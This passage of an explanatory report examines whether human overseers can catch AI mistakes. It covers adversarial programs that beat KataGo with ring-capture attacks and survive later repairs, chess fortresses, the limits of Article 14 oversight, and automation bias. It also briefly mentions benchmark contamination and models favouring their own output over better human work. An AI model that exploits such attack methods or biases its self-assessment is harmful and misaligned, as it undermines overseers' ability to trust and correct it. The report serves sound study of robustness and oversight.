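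Models may also have had more relevant practice than the participants. The foundation believes that developers' training data covered its two earlier puzzle tests, whether deliberately or not. On one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's own numbering of colours although the prompt had not mentioned it. Developers could also train a model on large numbers of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. The foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but does not rule it out. Participants also had relevant experience from years of everyday life and, in many cases, video games.

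ARC Prize cautions that the games are small and predictable, with fixed goals, and do not capture the complexity of the real world. The games also don't test the difficulty experts have in dropping old habits when a familiar game changes. Language models that answer without reasoning at length still have this difficulty with altered riddles. Success on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore strong evidence that a model can learn new rules quickly, but weaker evidence that it will notice when an old rule no longer applies.

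## Can people recognise mistakes that stronger systems miss?

People can recognise some mistakes that much stronger programs miss, especially when a short sequence of moves proves the mistake and someone has told them where to look. The clearest case comes from positions in Go that rarely arise in normal games, played under the ordinary rules. Even professionals have trouble telling whether a program's surprising move is a mistake when its value shows only much later.

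### Playing and judging

A Go player chooses among up to 361 points each turn, and one bad choice can lose the game. Judging a single move is a smaller task. To prove the move is a mistake, someone needs to find only one reply that punishes it and check that no defence works. A fairly weak player can do this if the sequence is only a few moves long.

Proving that a move is good is harder than proving that it is bad, because the judge has to consider every strong reply. If those replies don't quickly lead to a clear result, the judge must estimate who will be better off in the long run, which takes much the same skill as playing well.

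### A weak program that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The program learned from games against that version and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

Their first attacker beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about passing and trained a second attacker, which found a more robust weakness. The table shows the second attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

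| Continuations KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best people when it examines 4,096 continuations per move. At 10 million, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and reached a novice rank of about 17 kyu. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 points playing one colour and 65.5 playing the other.

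In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker sets up a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the stones inside it or some of those around it, but it tends to play elsewhere until it is too late.

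In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The attacker began its encirclement on move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the encircled stones until move 189. In such games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture.

An amateur can see the danger by counting the empty points next to each group. The stones inside the ring have few of these points left and no way to escape, so they are easy to capture in time. The researchers think that someone who has played for only a few months might find a move that saves the ring, based on the opinion of a Go expert on their team rather than a test with beginners. The attacker's low rank on the public server supports this view, although it may have played worse there because it predicted its human opponents'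 moves as if they were KataGo's.

The ring shape itself seems to cause KataGo's error. In similar positions, changing one stone to break the ring can greatly alter the network's estimate while barely affecting the game. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned a local method of judging whether stones are safe, and that this method fails for larger groups.

Looking further ahead helps but does not reliably solve the problem. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while examining 1 million continuations per move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win that game. Even when it examined 1 billion continuations, it chose a losing move in all five.

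### Who found the weakness?

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the study's authors, learned the strategy from records of the attacker's games. Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help against the strongest KataGo program then available on the same public server. Pelrine also gave the program head starts of three, five and then nine stones, and won every time. A human professional given nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone.

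However, a program developed by the research organisation FAR AI found the weakness, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this flaw before. People had few chances to notice it because such rings seldom appear in human games, as FAR AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) points out.

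After understanding the strategy, Pelrine used it to beat other programs too, including Leela Zero. The attacking program, which was trained only on KataGo, beat Leela Zero in just 6% of games.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even though KataGo examined only 32 continuations per move. But after further training against the new version, the attacker began to win again with a slightly different ring.

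In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program with a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. The table combines their results with the earlier ones, and every attacker in it captured rings.

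| Program under attack | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 continuations | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Defender after nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Transformer program | Not given | 78% at 65,536 |

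The figures from 2023 to 2024 show that practice against known attacks failed to protect KataGo from new ones. The rise in those figures is not evidence that KataGo became easier to beat, because the researchers trained the attackers differently. To a person, the new rings differed only subtly from the old ones and were about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could respond correctly to their attacks almost every time.

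The shape can greatly change the transformer program's estimate of who is winning. In one position on an 11×11 board, Black was winning, but the program put White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

Exploiting the repaired programs took more effort than defending against the attack would. A person who can recognise the mistake still has to play well enough to make the program commit it. Pelrine needed over 20 attempts to reproduce one attack on the December 2023 KataGo, although another attack worked on the third attempt.

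A search found no attacks or defences from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the current KataGo networks have the same weakness.

### Fortresses in chess

A chess fortress is a defensive position that the opponent cannot break, even with many more pieces. An engine may wrongly predict a win because it counts the extra pieces and would have to search very far ahead to detect that no progress is possible.

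In 2017 the Penrose Institute published an extreme example, a chess position in which Black has far more pieces than White, including three bishops that all move on dark squares. Black's other pieces are trapped, and White's king can stay on light squares, where the bishops cannot attack it. According to Futility Closet (2020), the physicist Roger Penrose, who co-founded the institute, explained that neither side can win if both play well, and that the game is a draw under the rule that ends it after 50 moves without progress.

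ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness?* reports that the engine Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead. Stockfish 8 gave Black a lead of 28 after five minutes, according to *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*. The institute said people see the solution almost at once. But it had also told them that White could draw or even win, so they knew the obvious verdict was wrong.

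An engine can misjudge such a position and still play it correctly. In the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*, the programmer Dann Corbit guessed that every strong engine would give the wrong score but still draw the game. He may have overestimated the engines. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) gave the position to a version of AlphaZero with a reduced training budget. Before any search, its network assigned every legal move about the same probability, although some of them lose.

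Zahavy and colleagues also tested this AlphaZero on 53 fortresses and similar positions, where it had to judge the likely result. It was right on only 3.64%. After it practised by playing against itself from those positions, without seeing the answers, it was right on 96.23%. When the researchers held some positions back from practice, it was right on 88.24% of them. But practice on one of Penrose's positions helped little with another, where it scored 11.76%. Chess players had composed or collected these puzzles to trick computers, and the researchers see no fundamental barrier to solving them.

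Some engines already evaluate certain fortresses correctly. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a Leela network that found the only move to hold a draw and correctly evaluated the position as drawn. Stockfish scored the same position at +7 even after examining 11 billion continuations; a score of +3 normally means that a win is over 99% likely. An error by one engine therefore need not reflect a weakness of machines in general.

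In 2026 Stockfish's developers announced that version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", but gave no figures. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 rating points stronger than version 18, though its announcement does not mention fortresses. The scores from Fritz 13 and Stockfish 8 are therefore a poor guide to how often current engines fail.

### Move 37

Experts can also suspect a mistake where there is none. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaZero, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone in a largely open area on the right of the board. One commentator called the move original but double-checked his screens for an error, according to Google Arts & Culture. The other said he had thought it was a mistake.

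AlphaGo won the game, and its developers later called the move critical. In a statement reproduced by History of Information, Google put the chance of a person playing it at 1 in 10,000, which measures how unusual the move was rather than how good.

The win is also imperfect evidence that the move was good, since a stronger player can make a mistake and still win. A researcher who worked on AlphaGo told the University of Toronto that it is generally hard in Go to say which moves are decisive. Even so, the commentators suspected the move mainly because it was strange, and they had no sequence of replies that showed it to be wrong. Sadler had similar trouble with strange engine moves in Chess960.

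Lee's only win shows that a good result can also make a flawed move look sound. Professionals called his move 78 in the fourth game "God's Touch". After reviewing it carefully, the professional commentator Michael Redmond was convinced that it did not work, although it had somehow led AlphaGo to make a fatal mistake (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*).

In the fifth game, AlphaGo again made an early move that looked like a mistake, but it went on to win. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) says the move might instead have been a creative new idea.

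### What makes a mistake recognisable?

People can check a ring attack by working out whether it ends in a capture. When KataGo examined 10 million continuations per move, its last chance to win came, on average, about eight moves before the capture. A player can follow a sequence of that length, especially if most of the moves are forced. In Penrose's position, a person can use a simple argument about which pieces can move instead of calculating. Move 37 had no comparable check, because its value depended on how the rest of the board developed.

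It also matters whether someone has pointed the person to the mistake. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not reliably improve its results by taking over some of its decisions. In their definition, an all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over. They explain that a person choosing alone would need to anticipate the program's failures or play better than it throughout. An amateur who can save a ring when asked might never interrupt KataGo at the right moment, particularly while it reports a 99% chance of winning.

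People knew to be suspicious of the ring games and the Penrose position because researchers had collected them as examples of failure. Such a collection cannot show how often people would be right overall, because it leaves out cases where people would have objected even though the program was right.

Suppose a program plays 1,000 moves, ten of which are serious mistakes. A reviewer spots nine of the ten but also objects to 5% of the 990 good moves, or about 50. Only nine of the 59 objections, about 15%, are correct. If researchers showed the reviewer only the ten mistakes, they would record a 90% success rate and never learn about the false alarms.

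A fairer test would mix mistakes with sound but surprising moves, without telling people how many of each to expect. Researchers could then count false alarms as well as missed mistakes.

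## Are human overseers more reliable than the system in unfamiliar cases?

Human overseers are sometimes more reliable than the system in unfamiliar cases, but research does not show that they generally are. An overseer who is less accurate than the system can still improve its results by stepping in mainly when it is wrong. Experiments with games rarely test whether people can tell when the system is wrong.

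### The assumption behind Article 14

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.

These duties do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the provisions the European Commission proposed to delay. The final amendment was in force by late July 2026. It moved the starting date for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by safety laws, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028.

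The power to overrule a system reduces harm only if people use it to correct more errors than they introduce. The usual argument that they will do so in unfamiliar cases combines five claims, and games can test only some of them. Article 14 itself does not say that people judge better than the system.

| Claim | What games can show |
|---|---|
| The system gets worse | Experiments test this directly. Losses range from tens of rating points for chess engines that search to an Atari agent's whole score. |
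| The person gets worse by less | Experiments can test this if they measure each side separately. It held for novices in many Atari games, but probably not for chess experts compared with engines. |
| The person ends up better | Raw scores or a match can test this. It happened in many Atari games, but is very unlikely in Chess960. |
| The person notices that the case is unfamiliar | Experiments seldom test this, because researchers usually announce the change or pick out the cases. |
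| The person has the time and authority to act | Games do not test this, because a player always gets a turn and needs nobody's permission to move. |

If human experts lose less skill than the system when the rules change, they become the better judges only if the difference between the two losses is larger than the system's original lead. Even then, they can correct the system's errors only in cases that they recognize as unfamiliar and have time to act on. An overseer who notices half of these cases, and has time to act in four-fifths of those, can correct at most 40% of the system's errors in unfamiliar cases.

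The altered riddles come closest to testing whether people notice a change. Nobody told people about the alterations, and they still answered about 80% correctly. However, they only had to read the question carefully, while an overseer has to realise that a system is facing a case it can't handle, often when it reports high confidence.

A case can also be unfamiliar to only the system or only the overseer. The Atari agents had never encountered a road without moving traffic, but every human participant had. In other fields, the overseer may have less relevant experience than the system, because current language models have learned from far more text than anyone could read.

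### When does an overseer improve the result?

Suppose that a system is right in a share p of cases. An overseer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its right answers. The share of correct final decisions is then:

accuracy with overseer = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

An overseer improves the result if c/f is greater than p/(1 − p), where c is the share of the system's errors that the overseer corrects, f is the share of its right answers that the overseer overturns, and p is the probability that the system is right. For example, an overseer who corrects half of the errors and overturns a tenth of the right answers has a c/f of 5, and so improves the result only if the system is right less than five-sixths of the time.

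| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that the system is right | 32 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| System alone | 97% | 70% |
| System with overseer | 88.8% | 78% |

The same person does harm by intervening in familiar cases but helps in unfamiliar ones. They would do best to intervene only in unfamiliar cases, but they would have to recognise when a case is unfamiliar.

A human overseer can improve on the system's results without being more accurate than the system. Someone who would be right in only 65% of the unfamiliar cases could reach 78% by overruling the system only when confident, if their mistakes differed from the system's. If they replaced every answer with their own, the result would be 65%, so an overseer who judges every case from scratch has to be more accurate than the system to improve on it.

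### People and models working together

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) studied this question outside games, through large randomised experiments on three prediction tasks. The experiments used both cases that resembled a model's training data and cases that did not. The aim was complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone. Because models do worse on unfamiliar cases, people should have more room to contribute there.

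The results differed clearly between familiar and unfamiliar cases, so a study that uses only familiar cases is a poor guide to how oversight works in unfamiliar ones. A model can lose much of its lead in unfamiliar cases and still be ahead, so the difference alone doesn't show that people are the better judges there.

Liu and colleagues also tried interactive explanations, which let people engage with the model's advice instead of just reading it. People found the assistance more useful, but their performance improved little, so a person's sense that a tool helps them is weak evidence that it does. The researchers also warn that such explanations may reinforce people's biases.

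The largest body of evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments measuring people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. This comparison sets a demanding standard, since a pair can do better than the person and still do worse than the system.

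Combining people with a system tended to improve results when people outperformed the system alone, and to worsen them when the system outperformed people. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, sums this up as poor performers making poor supervisors. In detecting fake reviews, for example, the system alone was right 73% of the time, and giving people the final decision made the results worse.

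If the same pattern holds when conditions change, and humans become more reliable than the system in unfamiliar cases, their oversight would go from worsening results to improving them. But Vaccaro and colleagues compared different tasks and systems rather than following one system from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones, so their result supports this prediction only indirectly.

An average can also hide a benefit confined to rare cases. Suppose that 2% of cases are unfamiliar and that an overseer raises accuracy in them from 50% to 80%. Overall accuracy rises by only 0.6 points. If the overseer also lowers accuracy by one point in the other 98% of cases, overall accuracy falls. An organisation might still want the overseer if mistakes in the unfamiliar cases were much more serious, as they could be in medicine or aviation.

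The experiments are also old. The Living Library gives their publication dates as January 2020 to June 2023, so they provide little evidence about the models of 2026. Human-AI combinations might now lose more often if those models are better than people at more of the tasks, but they might also gain more often if newer models make it clearer when people should doubt their output.

### Automation bias

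Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should count against it. A person may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the system gave no warning. Article 14 names this bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it.

The bias can develop from sensible habits. A reviewer who checks 100 cases a day from a system that makes one mistake in 1,000 will see a mistake about once every ten working days. Almost every check confirms that the system was right, so careful checking starts to seem like wasted effort. When an unfamiliar case arrives, it may look like all the others. A reviewer of KataGo's games against the ring attack would have had another reason to relax, because the program's estimate of its chance of winning stayed high until it was nearly too late.

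Automation bias is only one possible cause of the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found. People can also do worse than a system because they trust it too little and overrule good advice. In the fake-review task, either mistake would lower the result below 73%. Researchers can distinguish the two by recording each person's answer before and after they see the system's. People show automation bias when they abandon a right answer for a wrong one, and distrust when they keep a wrong answer despite good advice.

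Warning overseers that the system makes mistakes may reduce automation bias, but it may also lead them to overturn more of its right answers. In the example above, an overseer who corrected every error in familiar cases would still lower accuracy if they overturned more than about 3% of the right answers.

### Judging research proposals

Overseers often have to judge work whose quality nobody can check quickly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by having models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers estimated that other experts would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

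Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience produced the labels by scoring 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear.

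The discussion and filtering affect the comparison with models. Before these steps, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The 77% figure therefore reflects how well experts agree on clear cases, not how well they judge proposals in general. From the discussions, the team attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations about what would work and 17% to one person misreading the text.

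The experts also supplied the answers that the test counts as correct, so a person scores well by agreeing with colleagues who have similar training, and a model by predicting what those colleagues prefer. If a model recognised a good proposal that the experts underrated, its answer would be marked wrong. TASTE shows that people in this field share a judgement that models do not reproduce, but it cannot show that this judgement picks the research that turns out best.

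Still, some of the models' errors look like real faults. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed on only about four of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

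More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort and 60% at its maximum. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between models mean little. The pairs also overlap, because they draw on only 50 proposals.

Both the researchers and the models may have performed below their best. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objects that the models could not search the web. Real overseers are often short of time too, but a funder choosing between projects that would take months could spend longer on each proposal.

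TASTE did not change any familiar rules, so it does not measure a loss of skill. It is relevant to oversight because unfamiliar cases often can't be checked quickly, as with move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. In such cases an overseer has to rely on the kind of judgement that the test is meant to measure.

### The case for a human overseer

People often know what they want from a system even when it has learned to do something else. In Kangaroo, the Atari agents had learned to pursue monkeys, while people knew that the aim was to reach the joey. An overseer who knows the aim can see that something has gone wrong without being the better player.

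A high score for general ability is a poor guarantee that a model will do what a user or organisation needs. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's opinion, but a test by the research group Epoch AI gives it some support. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six recent models were given tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general ability.

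People's mistakes also differ from a program's. An amateur can save a ring of stones that KataGo abandons, whereas a second copy of KataGo would probably have the same blind spot. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a reviewer. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to a test's setup can lead model reviewers to very different verdicts on the same question.

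General knowledge also helps people when a change removes something a system relied on, as it did in the altered Atari games. But current language models have broad knowledge too, so this gives people a much smaller advantage over them than over an Atari agent.

Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, offer some evidence that people still have better research judgement. They gave six language models the literature available in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the field but fell far short on concrete approaches. As with TASTE, the standard was what people chose, so a model would get no credit for proposing a better approach than the one a field pursued.

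### The case against

Models do better in comparisons judged by outcomes rather than by experts' preferences. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight new problems in AI research. A separate program wrote the code for every model so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Twenty-four experts took part, and the best expert attempt on each problem set the human standard. The experts used 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but the whole range favors the model.

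In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known faults in models, such as deception and flattery. The best of their methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve the results. The agents could run experiments and improve their benchmark scores step by step, so the comparison does not measure judgement alone. But it gives little support to the idea that expert guidance always helps.

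People are not always more reliable than systems in unfamiliar cases. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human reference on almost every level of the new games in ARC-AGI-3. Familiar solutions can also mislead human experts. When one was available, chess experts performed like players rated about 600 points lower. An overseer who sees a plausible answer on the screen could likewise stop looking for a better one.

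The benchmarks that favour models are of limited use for judging oversight. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can already measure, which they say makes the work safer to automate. They cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets errors through. Organisations have the most reason to want an overseer for those tasks, but the least evidence that one would notice a mistake.
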